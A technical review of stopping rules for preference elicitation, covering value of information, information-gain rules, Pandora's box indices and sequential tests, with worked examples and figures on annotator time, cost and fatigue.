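# When to stop asking: stopping rules for preference elicitation under query cost and annotator fatigue

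## Asking people what they prefer, and why the questions must end

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to find out what they want, so that a person or a computer system can choose on their behalf. Its uses range from product websites to clinical decisions. Chatbot developers also depend on it. They ask people to compare two replies to the same prompt, then adjust the model towards the kind of reply that people pick.

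The system usually shows two options and the person picks one. Such a question is a *query*, and the person who answers it is the *respondent*, or the *annotator* if their task is to label data. Each answer reduces the system's uncertainty but uses up some of the respondent's time and goodwill, so at some point another answer is no longer worth having. A stopping rule determines when that point has been reached.

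### The loop

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gave the problem a formal shape. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of acting step by step on incomplete information.) A system must take one decision from a fixed list. It has the probability that each decision leads to each outcome. What it lacks is the respondent's *utilities*, the numbers that express how good each outcome is for that person, so it works with a probability distribution over what those numbers might be. It then goes round a loop:

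1. Choose a query.
2. Put it to the respondent and record the answer.
3. Update the probabilities in the light of the answer. The updated distribution is the *posterior*.
4. Stop and recommend the option with the highest expected utility, or go back to the first step.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) used simulated respondents to compare two methods for the first step, choosing a pair. One picks the pair that should reveal most, given the answers so far, and the other draws pairs at random. The loop runs for a set number of comparisons and then returns its best guess, so the fourth step, deciding whether to stop, involves no judgement.

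### What an answer tells the system

Updating needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how probable each answer is given what the respondent really prefers. A widely used one is the logistic model:

P(respondent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are the utilities of the two options, and β sets how closely the answers follow them. At β = 0 the respondent picks at random, and at a very large β they almost always pick the better option. With more than two options, the probability of picking one is e^(β × its utility) divided by the sum of e^(β × utility) over all the options, a formula called softmax. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of how developers train language models on comparisons, point out that only the gap between utilities enters the formula. Adding 100 to both utilities doesn't change the probability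 of either answer, so comparisons can never reveal how good anything is in absolute terms.

Other choice models differ in how errors depend on the gap. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) uses the probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal one and behaves much the same. Boutilier keeps the error probabilities fixed for each type of query. *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) does too, so its respondent errs with the same probability however close the two options are.

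For example, a system must choose between plan A and plan B for someone. Given what the system knows, A is better for that person by 10 units of utility with probability 0.6 and worse by 10 units with probability 0.4. The system can ask "A or B?", and the answer is right with a fixed probability r, the respondent's *reliability*. Suppose r = 0.8 and the answer is "A".

Bayes' rule gives the update. Multiply the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the observed answer if that possibility were true, then divide by the total. An answer of "A" can come about in two ways. Either A is better and the respondent answers correctly, which has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, or B is better and the respondent slips, which has probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. So:

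P(A is better, given the answer "A") = 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) = 0.857

An answer of "B" would have lowered the probability to 0.12 / 0.44 = 0.273, and the system would then recommend B. The calculation is quicker in odds. Before the query, the odds on A are 1.5 to 1. Each "A" answer multiplies them by r / (1 − r), which is 4, and each "B" answer divides them by 4, so an "A" and a "B" cancel out.

The logistic model can reproduce this reliability of 0.8 at a gap of 10 units with a β of about 0.139. With the same β, reliability at a gap of 1 unit is only 0.535, barely better than chance. At that smaller gap, the respondent would have to answer "A" ten more times than "B" to shift the odds as far as a single "A" does at 10 units. Comparisons between nearly equal options therefore take the most questions to settle, even though a mistake there matters least.

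Lin and colleagues observed an error rate of about 10% in pilot studies at Meta, which would put r near 0.9. Another way to estimate r is to repeat some queries without warning. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had art experts compare pairs of paintings, with 30 repeated pairs for each expert. They gave the same answer again between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. If each answer errs independently, two answers agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², so those rates imply reliabilities of very roughly 0.88 to 0.97. These estimates are too high if experts tend to repeat their mistakes, because a repeated mistake counts as agreement.

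### What an answer costs

*Query cost* is everything used to get one more answer. Boutilier includes the mental burden on the respondent, the time taken and the computation required, but doesn't present the list as complete. Time is the easiest of these to measure.

In the five pilot studies at Meta, data scientists and engineers compared pairs of possible experimental results, each described by four to nine numbers. Their average time per comparison ranged from 7.8 to 12.7 seconds across the pilots, and Lin and colleagues estimated conservatively that 75 comparisons would take about 15 minutes. People can answer moral questions just as quickly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants took 7.5 to 9.8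 seconds on average for the cases the researchers tracked, and took longer on the cases that divided them.

Comparisons take much longer when annotators have to read. The art experts had median times of 21 to 28 seconds per pair, in software that kept each pair on the screen for at least 10 seconds. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators who compared chatbot replies averaged 56 to 57 seconds. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) gave annotators two long answers to a deliberately difficult question, and just choosing between them took 419 seconds, almost seven minutes. That is more than fifty times the quickest figure from Meta, so a stopping rule with a query cost suited to one task could be badly wrong for another.

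These last two figures probably understate the time involved. He et al. removed idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, and CH-Wang et al. dropped outlying times to reduce the effect of breaks and distractions. Both steps make sense for measuring active work, but they may also remove signs of fatigue, since a respondent who is tired of answering may well pause.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human preference sample costs $1.30 to $1.55, calculated by dividing the reported payments to crowdworkers on an earlier project by the number of samples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a lower range of $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair, for work that took from 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Synthetic samples in *Human or Synthetic?*, for which language models supplied both the conversation and the judgement, cost one to two cents each. They may be good enough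 for training a model on general tastes, but they are a poor substitute when the aim is to learn what one particular person wants.

The form of a query also affects its cost. *Beyond Labels* (2026) defines cost as the expected number of seconds an annotator needs, and models it as rising linearly with the number of words on the screen. Pairs are about as short as a query can get, which is one reason they are so common. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants spent 10.7 seconds on a comparison and 27.3 on a direct rating. Comparisons are not always faster, though. The experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* had median times of 12 to 46 seconds for rating a single painting, and some of them rated a painting faster than any of them compared a pair. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the number of items, and comparisons took up 108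 of the roughly 115 hours those experts worked.

A respondent's patience is harder to value than time or money. But a rule that weighs the burden of asking against the benefit needs both on one scale, so someone has to decide how much utility a minute of the respondent's irritation is worth.

### Stopping short of certainty

In the example of plans A and B, suppose the respondent keeps answering "A" and each answer has an independent chance of being wrong. The probability that A is better rises from 0.6 to 0.857, then to 0.96, then to 0.99, but never reaches 1. The first answer adds 26 percentage points, the second 10 and the third 3, while the cost of asking stays the same or grows.

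A decision also normally requires less than full knowledge of someone's preferences. Boutilier observes that a respondent's view of an impossible outcome has no bearing on the choice, and that even relevant information may barely improve the decision. The system can safely do without information that would improve the decision too little to justify obtaining it.

The number of possible questions is also a problem. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, note that comparing 15 alternatives in every possible pair takes 105 judgements. At the speeds from Meta, that would take 14 to 22 minutes. At 419 seconds each, it would take over 12 hours. Many of those comparisons would be between alternatives that are clearly not the best. Others would be between near-equals, where finding the better one may take many queries even though the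 respondent would lose little by choosing either.

So the system has to stop while some doubt remains, and there are four main kinds of rule for when:

- A value-of-information rule stops when the best available query would improve the final decision, on average, by less than the query costs.
- A fixed budget ends the session after a set number of queries, minutes or dollars.
- A confidence threshold ends it once the posterior probability that the recommended option is the best one reaches a chosen level, such as 95%.
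- A regret bound ends it once the utility that the respondent could lose by accepting the recommendation is small enough.

Designers can choose the stopping rule largely independently of the rest of the loop. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek run a single procedure that can end on a budget, on a limit to the probability of a wrong choice, or on a limit to the probability of losing more than a set tolerance. The user's fatigue can also end the questions, whichever rule the designer chose. Escamocher and colleagues include it among the reasons an interaction may finish, and say that the system should still be able to make a recommendation when the interaction finishes early.

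### Random error, fatigue and drift

In the A-or-B example, every answer has the same reliability, 0.8. Real respondents' reliability varies, and three things that look alike in the data need different treatment.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes random error as unsystematic variation, which makes labels more variable without pushing them in any consistent direction. Collecting more answers averages it out. *Fatigue* is a fall in reliability, or a rise in the effort each answer takes, caused by having answered many queries. *Drift* is any change over time in how a respondent answers the same question, whatever the cause. Fatigue that alters the answers therefore counts as drift, but a respondent may also drift because they are getting better at the task or have changed their mind. Keswani and colleagues simulate a case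 on the border between fatigue and drift, in which the respondent starts to apply a simpler preference partway through to save effort.

Annotation records can help distinguish random error from drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in language technology papers, two annotators labelled some items twice without being told which. The first gave the same label on 61 of 80 repeats, switching to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like random error. The second was more consistent, matching on 67 of 80, but on one group of items used "annoying" 5.6% of the time in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Fatigue should build up during a session, so a jump between days points to drift with some other cause.

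*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individual crowd workers who each labelled 200 images in sequence. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, as a tired or bored person would. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Fatigue cannot explain the early improvement. Both workers were picked because their curves were so distinct, so we cannot infer from them how common such changes are. Preferences, unlike these images, also have no correct labels to check answers against.

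Preference questions have no correct answers, so a changed answer may be a slip or a real change in preference. Boerstler and colleagues asked people about the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their own usual choice 10 to 18% of the time on controversial cases, and 1% of the time or less on the uncontroversial cases in the larger study. The logistic model predicts this pattern, since people slip more often when the choice is close. But statistical models fitted to different sessions of the same person made different predictions, so some of the inconsistency may come from preferences changing over time.

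Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add the harder case of people who sometimes answer without having a preference. They argue that treating inconsistency as random error is reasonable when respondents understand the question the same way, hold stable views and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. When someone has no view, r is meaningless because the answer has no preference to match.

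A system that stops at a confidence threshold will tend to stop too soon if it mistakes fatigue for steady random error. Suppose the respondent choosing between A and B is tired and r has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. An answer of "A" should raise the probability that A is better from 0.6 to only 0.692, but a system that still assumes r is 0.8 will raise it to 0.857.

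## Theory: stopping when the next question is worth less than it costs

To apply a value-of-information rule, a system must work out how much one more answer would improve its recommendation. An answer helps only if it might change that recommendation.

### What one answer is worth

In the earlier example of plans A and B, if utility is measured relative to plan B, then B scores 0 and A scores +10 with probability 0.6 or −10 with probability 0.4. If the system acts now, it recommends A, whose expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

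Suppose the system asks first and the respondent's reliability is 0.8. As before, a correct "A" has probability 0.48 and a mistaken "A" has probability 0.08. The system recommends A either way, which adds 10 × (0.48 − 0.08) = 4 to the average score. If the answer is "B", plan A's expected score is negative, so the system recommends B and scores 0. Asking first is therefore worth 4, which is 2 more than acting now.

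This difference is the *expected value of information*, or EVOI. In the general form that Boutilier uses:

EVOI(query) = Σ P(answer) × (best expected utility after that answer) − (best expected utility now)

The sum runs over the possible answers. EVOI is never negative, because the system can always ignore what it hears.

For any reliability r, an "A" answer contributes 10 × (0.6r − 0.4(1 − r)) = 10r − 4. A "B" answer contributes nothing, provided that it makes the system switch to plan B. Subtracting the 2 that the system could have had without asking gives:

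EVOI = 10r − 6

If the respondent is perfectly reliable, the query is worth 4. This is also the most that any series of questions could add to this decision, since a perfect answer leaves nothing more to learn. At r = 0.7 the query is worth 1, half its value at 0.8. At r = 0.6 it is worth nothing, because a "B" answer lowers the probability that A is better to exactly one half, which gives the system no reason to switch. Below 0.6 the formula gives a negative value, but the true EVOI stays at 0 because the system recommends A whatever the respondent answers.

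### The one-step rule

Under the simplest stopping rule, the system asks the query whose EVOI exceeds its cost by the most. If no query's EVOI exceeds its cost, the system stops and makes a recommendation. This is the *one-step rule*, since the system values each query as though it would be the last. Boutilier credits the approach to Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr, who applied it to preference elicitation in 2000.

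With r = 0.8 and a cost of 0.1 per query, the system asks the first question because its EVOI of 2 is far above the cost. After an "A", the probability that A is better is 0.857. A "B" on the next query would only bring it back to 0.6, and the system would still recommend A. Since no single answer can change the recommendation, the next query has an EVOI of 0 and the system stops. After a "B", the probability is 0.273 and the system would recommend B. One "A" would now reverse that recommendation, so the next query has an EVOI of 0.73 and the system asks again.

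If the choice model is right, the rule can stop too early but never too late. It continues only when a query's EVOI exceeds its cost, and in that case asking the query and then stopping is better than stopping now.

### Stopping too early

If the reliability drops to 0.6, one answer is worth 0, so the one-step rule stops immediately at any positive cost.

But two answers with independent errors are together worth 0.48, although one answer alone is worth nothing. The probability that A is better and both answers are "B" is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096, while the probability that B is better and both answers are "B" is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. Plan B is therefore the better choice after two "B" answers, and switching to it avoids an average loss of 10 × (0.144 − 0.096) = 0.48. Any other pair of answers leaves the recommendation at A and so adds no value.

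At 0.1 per query, asking both questions costs 0.2 and gains 0.48. If the first answer is "A", the second can't change anything, so asking the second question only after a "B" lowers the average cost without reducing the gain. The first answer is "B" with probability 0.48, so this plan takes 1.48 queries on average and has an average net gain of 0.332.

Even that is well short of what the system could achieve. The best plan at this query cost is to keep asking until the "A" answers lead by three or the "B" answers lead by five. The "B" answers need a longer lead because the starting odds of 1.5 to 1 are worth one "A" answer. On average this plan takes about 12.4 queries, which cost 1.24, and raises the expected utility of the final decision from 2 to 4.35, for a net gain of 1.11. This assumes that the respondent is no less reliable at the twelfth question than at the first, which may well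 be false, but stopping before the first question is still a serious error.

The same thing can happen even if every answer is perfectly accurate, as in an example from Boutilier. There are seven possible outcomes, the first six arranged in a circle. The respondent loves two neighbouring outcomes in the circle, cares little for the other four, and likes the seventh, a safe outcome, fairly well. The system considers each of the six neighbouring pairs equally likely to be the one the respondent loves. It can choose among seven decisions. Six are risky, one for each pair, and bring about either member of the pair with equal probability. The seventh guarantees the safe outcome.

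On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the loved outcomes average 0.95, the others 0.05 and the safe one 0.75. With no further information, a risky decision is worth only 0.35, so the system should play safe. If it asks whether the respondent loves the first outcome and they do, two pairs are still possible. Choosing the decision for one of them gives 0.95 if that pair is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, since the two pairs overlap in one outcome. The average is 0.725, just below 0.75. If the respondent doesn't love the first outcome, four pairs remain and the risky decisions are worth even less. No single answer changes the recommendation, so every query has an EVOI of 0, and under the one-step rule the system plays safe without asking anything.

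A second question, or at most a third, would identify the pair and raise the value of the decision to 0.95. With error-free answers, identifying the pair takes 2.67 queries on average. At Boutilier's query cost of 0.02, the total cost is about 0.05, for a gain of 0.2. In his version the answers have a 3% error rate, which reduces the gain but does not change the conclusion.

### Treating the whole session as one decision

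The remedy in principle is to value a query by everything that might follow it. Boutilier's POMDP does this. The hidden state is the respondent's utilities, which do not change during the session. Write V(P) for the most that the system can expect from here on when its posterior is P. With costs as positive numbers:

V(P) = the larger of
(a) the best expected utility from deciding now, and
(b) the maximum over queries of −cost + γ × Σ P(answer) × V(posterior after that answer)

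The system should stop when (a) is at least as large as (b). The factor γ discounts for delay and is 0.95 in one of Boutilier's examples. If γ is 1, the query costs are the only reason to stop.

The one-step rule differs from this only in replacing the V on the right with the value of deciding immediately after the answer, which leaves out the option of asking again. In the A-or-B example at r = 0.6, all the value of asking comes from that option. A first "B" answer doesn't change the recommendation, but it makes the odds even, and one more answer is then worth 1.

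The equation is hard to solve because V appears on both sides and the system needs its value for every posterior it might reach. In the A-or-B example the posterior is one number, but when the unknown is a list of utilities, the posterior is a distribution over many dimensions. Boutilier approximated V in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main stage of the calculation took about 3.3 hours on a 2002 desktop computer, and choosing an action during a session then took a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was loose enough that the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

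Designers can also compromise by having the system look two or three questions ahead, which would at least partly fix both examples above. But a system that looks n questions ahead will still stop too early if changing its recommendation would take at least n + 1 answers.

### Counting information instead of utility

Another approach avoids the problem by scoring each query on how much it reveals about the respondent. A query may reveal something even if it can't change the decision by itself. At r = 0.6, the first answer to "A or B?" has an EVOI of 0 but an *information gain* of 0.028 bits.

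Information gain is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty calculated as −Σ p × log₂(p), summed over the possibilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a 60–40 question has 0.971 bits, and a settled question has 0. The information gain of a query also equals the uncertainty about the respondent's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if their preferences were already known. Subtracting the second term lowers the information gain of questions that the respondent can hardly answer.

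Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, based a stopping rule on information gain. Their robot learns how a person wants it to move by showing them possible movements and asking which they prefer. The researchers point out that a robot with no idea of the right speed might ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. This question splits the possibilities in half, but it has low information gain because the person can't tell the options apart.

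For stopping, they subtract a cost from the information gain of each query and look for the query with the best balance:

best balance = maximum over queries of (information gain − cost)

The robot asks while the best balance is zero or more, and stops when it is negative. The cost can stand for the time an answer takes, how hard the query is to interpret, or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. This is a one-step rule that uses bits instead of utility. Bıyık and colleagues state a theorem that it is optimal, meaning that the robot should stop if and only if the best balance is negative. If that were right, the robot would never need to look more than one question ahead.

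Half of the theorem is straightforward. If some query has a positive balance, asking it and then stopping beats stopping now. (At a balance of exactly zero the two are equally good.) For the other half, they suppose that every query has a negative balance and consider any longer series of queries:

1. The total information from the series is the information from the first answer, plus what the second adds to the first, plus what the third adds to the first two, and so on. This is the chain rule for information, and it always holds.
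2. What an answer adds after earlier answers is no more than it would have provided if the system had asked that query straight away. This is a property of diminishing returns called *submodularity*.
3. So the balance of the whole series is no more than the sum of the balances that its queries have now.
4. Each of those is negative, so the sum is negative, and the series isn't worth starting.

EVOI needs lookahead because it fails at step 2, which requires diminishing returns. At r = 0.6, one answer is worth 0 and a second adds 0.48. Information gain does have diminishing returns in the sense that step 2 requires, as long as the respondent's errors on different queries are independent, but the proof covers only a series of queries that the system fixes in advance.

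### When the second question depends on the first answer

A system that updates after each answer can use the first answer to choose its second query, and then step 3 no longer follows. The example below shows this for choice models in general, assuming only that the respondent answers at random when a question doesn't concern them.

A travel service wants to know what kind of holiday someone would like. They prefer a city with probability 0.6 and a beach with probability 0.4. City people are equally likely to prefer museums or restaurants, and beach people are equally likely to prefer surfing or sailing. Anyone who is asked about the wrong kind of holiday picks an answer by tossing a coin. The service has three queries:

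| Query | Information if asked first | Information once the service knows "city" or "beach" |
|---|---|---|
| City or beach? | 0.971 bits | 0 |
| Museums or restaurants? | 0.6 bits | 1 bit for a city person, 0 for a beach person |
| Surfing or sailing? | 0.4 bits | 1 bit for a beach person, 0 for a city person |

Suppose each query costs the equivalent of 0.98 bits. The best single query, "city or beach?", has a balance of 0.971 − 0.98 = −0.009, and the other two are far worse. By the theorem, the service should ask nothing.

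But it could ask "city or beach?" and then whichever follow-up fits the answer. The first answer provides 0.971 bits and the second always provides 1 bit, for a total of 1.971 bits at a query cost of 1.96. The net gain is 0.011 bits, so stopping was not optimal.

Step 2 of the proof holds throughout, since no query becomes more informative on average. If the service always followed up with "museums or restaurants?", the second answer would provide 1 bit for city people and nothing for beach people, an average of 0.6 bits, the same as at the start. But after each possible first answer, *some* query has become more informative, and the service can pick that one. The proof takes an average for each fixed query, whereas an adaptive system picks the best query after each answer and then averages.

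The margin of 0.011 bits becomes much larger with slightly different numbers. Suppose city and beach are equally likely and the respondent answers "city or beach?" correctly with probability 0.89. Each of the three queries then provides about 0.5 bits if asked first. At a cost of 0.51 bits per query, asking any one of them alone loses about 0.01 bits, so the theorem again implies asking nothing. After the first answer, however, the matching follow-up provides 0.89 bits. The two-question plan therefore yields 1.39 bits at a cost of 1.02, a net gain of 0.37 bits, which is more than a quarter of the information it collects.

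The logistic choice model used in the robot experiments can approximate this example arbitrarily closely. In that model, a person who gives no weight to the one feature that distinguishes two movements chooses between them at random. But the example also requires a population that divides sharply into types. Bıyık and colleagues drew their simulated people's weights evenly from all directions, and conditional plans may gain little in that case. The example disproves the theorem as a general statement but does not establish how much the rule loses in a typical application.

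The gap remains in later versions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, restate the theorem with the same proof and no extra conditions. The 2019 paper had also used submodularity to guarantee that choosing queries one at a time gathers nearly as much information as the best possible sequence. The 2020 article withdraws that guarantee on the grounds that information gain is submodular but not *adaptive submodular*, meaning that its diminishing returns may not hold when the system chooses each query based on earlier answers. The same objection applies to the stopping proof, which the article repeats unchanged.

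Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), does the same. An appendix on a related method even explains that guarantees of this type hold only when the system selects all its queries before seeing any results.

The theorem requires either that the system commit to its questions in advance or that no possible answer can make another query more informative, after allowing for costs, than the best one is now. The proof also assumes that future queries will cost at least as much as current ones. This holds if respondents tire and each answer takes more effort. But if they speed up with practice, a question that isn't worth asking now could become worth asking later.

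### Pandora's box

The one-step test for stopping is exactly right in one well-known problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) use this problem to introduce a wider theory of search.

A searcher faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize. For each box, the searcher knows the probability of each possible prize size and the cost of opening the box. They may open as many boxes as they like, in any order, but can keep only one prize, from a box they have opened. In preference elicitation, a box could be a flat to rent, and opening it would mean asking the respondent to study the details until they know exactly how much they would like to live there.

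Scully and Terenin give an example in which the searcher already holds a prize of 10 and two boxes are still closed:

| Box | Contents | Cost to open | Expected improvement on 10, less cost | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 or 0, equally likely | 1 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 13 |

Both boxes are worth opening. The one-step approach opens box 1 first, because it offers the larger expected improvement, and opens box 2 only if box 1 is empty. This is worth 11.3 on average. Starting with box 2 is worth 11.4, because a searcher who starts with box 1 stops at 14 half the time and never learns whether box 2 held 18.

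Weitzman's solution gives each box an *index*, the size of prize in hand at which opening the box would break even. For box 1, the equation is 0.5 × (14 − index) = 1, so the index is 12. For box 2, it is 0.2 × (18 − index) = 1, so the index is 13. The searcher opens boxes from highest index to lowest and stops when the best prize in hand is larger than every remaining index. No other policy does better on average.

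The index changes the order in which the searcher opens the boxes but not the test for stopping. A prize in hand exceeds a box's index exactly when the expected improvement from opening that box is less than its cost. Stopping when the prize exceeds every unopened box's index is therefore the same as stopping when no unopened box is worth opening by itself.

The one-step test works here because the boxes are independent and opening one reveals everything in it. Opening a box doesn't change what the searcher can expect from the others, and the best prize found so far can only improve, so a box that isn't worth opening now never will be. The test failed for plans A and B because a "B" answer raised the value of the next query from 0 to 1. In the travel example, the first answer also raised the value of a follow-up, from 0.6 bits to 1. The one-step test is safe when no possible answer could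 turn a query that isn't worth its cost into one that is.

Real preference queries rarely meet this condition. A person who likes one flat with a balcony will probably like others, so the boxes are not independent. A comparison between two flats doesn't open either box, and the answer may be wrong. A system can also recommend a flat the respondent has never looked at. Scully and Terenin discuss this last variation, called optional inspection, as one where the index is no longer exactly optimal.

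### An index rule for options that resemble each other

*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends Weitzman's rule to related options. Bayesian optimisation finds good settings for something that is slow or expensive to test, such as a machine-learning model. Each test gives a score for one setting and some evidence about similar settings. The rule, first made public in 2025, recalculates every index after each result and stops when no untested setting has an index better than the best score so far. As with the boxes, this is the same as stopping when no single test has an expected improvement greater than its cost.

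The proof of optimality no longer applies when the options are related. Xie and colleagues instead prove that, if the system also chooses its tests by one of two matching methods, the expected total of regret and testing costs is no higher than if it had stopped after the first test. They show that no better general guarantee is possible, since stopping immediately is the best policy when costs are high enough.

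The guarantee also limits the likely length of a session. Suppose the first option is expected to fall 20 units short of the best one, and each query costs 1 unit. The expected total cost is then at most 21 units, so with probability at least 95%, the session will end within 21 / 0.05 = 420 queries. This proves that the questions will stop, but the limit is too high to reassure a respondent.

Two problems would need attention before anyone used the rule on people. First, the theory assumes exact scores, and Xie and colleagues leave noisy ones to future work. Second, in their main experiments they don't let the system stop during the first 20 tests, because the statistical model is still unstable and can give false signals to stop. That minimum is manageable when a computer runs the tests, but 20 questions may be a person's whole session.

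Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Staged Pandora's Box*, separate the two complications. They let the searcher inspect a candidate in stages, each with its own inspection cost, and switch to another candidate and come back. For example, a respondent might look at a flat's photographs before reading the lease. If the candidates are independent, a suitably extended index is still exactly optimal. The index is calculated backwards from the last stage, so for a partly inspected candidate it includes the value of being able to inspect further.

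If observing one candidate also gives information about others, no rule that evaluates each candidate separately can always be optimal. Vu and colleagues prove this with two problems. Every candidate, taken alone, looks the same in both, but the best one to inspect first differs because the candidates are connected in different ways. Most preference elicitation works this way, since systems ask about a few options in order to learn about many.

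### How many minutes is a bit worth?

Each of these rules subtracts a cost from a benefit, so the two must be in the same units. EVOI and Pandora's box at least make it clear that someone must judge how much better a decision the respondent would want in return for one more question. Boutilier sets the query cost at 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01 in three different examples, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. At 0.08, thirteen questions would cost more than the difference between the worst outcome and the best, while at 0.01 it would take more than a hundred. These figures are illustrative, but the stopping point depends on which one is used.

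Suppose one unit of utility in the A-or-B example is worth a dollar to the respondent, and they value their time at $18 an hour, or half a cent per second. The EVOI at r = 0.8 is then $2. A comparison that takes 10 seconds, about as long as those in the pilot studies at Meta, costs 5 cents and is clearly worth asking. One that takes 419 seconds, like the comparisons of long chatbot answers, costs about $2.10, so the system should decide without it. If a unit is worth ten dollars instead, both comparisons are worth asking.

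Answers to ordinary queries do not supply this exchange rate. Choices between options reveal differences in utility, and a logistic model can measure those differences only relative to the randomness in the respondent's choices. A designer could include minutes or dollars among the options' features, so that the choices show what the respondent would give up to save time. Otherwise somebody has to set the rate by judgement. When the respondent is a paid annotator, the annotator bears the tedium while someone else gets the benefit, and the wage only roughly compensates for the tedium.

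Rules that count bits have a further problem, because a bit has no fixed value in utility. If every utility in the A-or-B example were multiplied by a thousand, a wrong choice would be a thousand times worse, but the information gain would stay the same. The value of a bit also changes from question to question within a session. At r = 0.8, the first answer provides 0.268 bits and improves the decision by 2 units. If that answer is "A", a second would provide another 0.141 bits but would not by itself improve the decision. Stating the query cost in bits therefore puts a value on knowledge about the respondent in general. That makes sense if the system will use the knowledge for many later decisions, as a household robot would, but much less sense if there is only one decision to make.

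Bıyık and colleagues chose their cost by simulating 100 people and noting when the robot's estimate of each person's preferences levelled off. For each person, they found the cost constant that would have made the best next question worth exactly what it cost at that moment. They then used the average constant in tests on 100 other simulated people. This is a reasonable way to detect that learning has slowed, but it ignores how long people take to answer. The cost would be the same whether an answer took two seconds or two minutes. In simulations, the rule stops close to the best point, but this cost also determines which point counts as best.

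Xie and colleagues multiply costs by a conversion rate, λ, chosen by whoever sets the problem. For example, someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds to improve a model's accuracy by 0.01 has a λ of 0.00001 per second. They insist that λ is part of the problem, not a setting to adjust until the results look good.

Where no natural rate exists, they derive one from a budget:

λ = U / (B − C)

Here U is the expected shortfall of the first option, B is the budget and C is the cost of the first query. With a shortfall of 20 units, a budget of 11 minutes and a first query that takes 1 minute, λ is 2 units of utility per minute. The expected length of the session is then guaranteed not to exceed 11 minutes, though individual sessions can run longer. This λ may also be too high and leave much of the budget unused. For that case, Xie and colleagues suggest a variant that halves λ and continues each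 time the rule would stop.

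## Theory: stopping at a chosen confidence or after a fixed number of questions

A designer who can't quantify the query cost can set a confidence threshold instead. The system then keeps asking, regardless of that cost, until it is, say, 95% sure of its recommendation.

### Counting answers in the A-or-B example

A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. In the example of plans A and B, the odds on A start at 1.5 to 1. At a reliability of 0.8, each "A" answer multiplies them by 4 and each "B" answer divides them by 4. Two "A" answers take the odds to 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96, and the system stops. Two "B" answers raise the probability that B is better only to 0.914, and a third raises it to 0.977. Since an "A" and a "B" cancel out, the system stops as soon as it has two more "A" than "B" answers, or three more "B" than "A".

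This takes 3.7 queries on average. About 40% of sessions end after two queries, and about 7% take more than seven. The system recommends the worse plan 3.3% of the time, which is below the permitted 5% because each answer changes the odds by a factor of 4, so the last answer overshoots the threshold.

With a reliability of 0.6, each answer changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The session then stops only when "A" leads by seven answers or "B" by nine, and its average length grows to 36 queries. At the earlier query cost of 0.1, these queries use 3.60 units of utility to improve the decision by 3.62, a net gain of about 0.02. The best plan at that query cost took about 12.4 queries and had a net gain of 1.11. A 95% confidence threshold doesn't account for what is at stake, so a system that uses it can easily ask too much or too little.

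### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised this kind of rule for testing military equipment during the Second World War and published it in 1945. His test decides between two hypotheses by their *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the results so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The tester keeps observing while the ratio lies between two limits and stops when it crosses either.

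Posterior odds are prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so stopping at a 95% posterior is equivalent to Wald's test with limits that depend on the prior. Here the prior odds are 1.5 in favour of A, so the likelihood ratio must reach 19 / 1.5 = 12.7 in favour of A or 19 × 1.5 = 28.5 in favour of B. Questioning therefore stops at a lead of two "A" answers, which gives a ratio of 16, or three "B" answers, which gives 64.

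Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates at least as low as the sequential rule's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A system that always asked seven questions and followed the majority of the answers would also recommend the worse plan 3.3% of the time, but the sequential rule asks only 3.7 questions on average.

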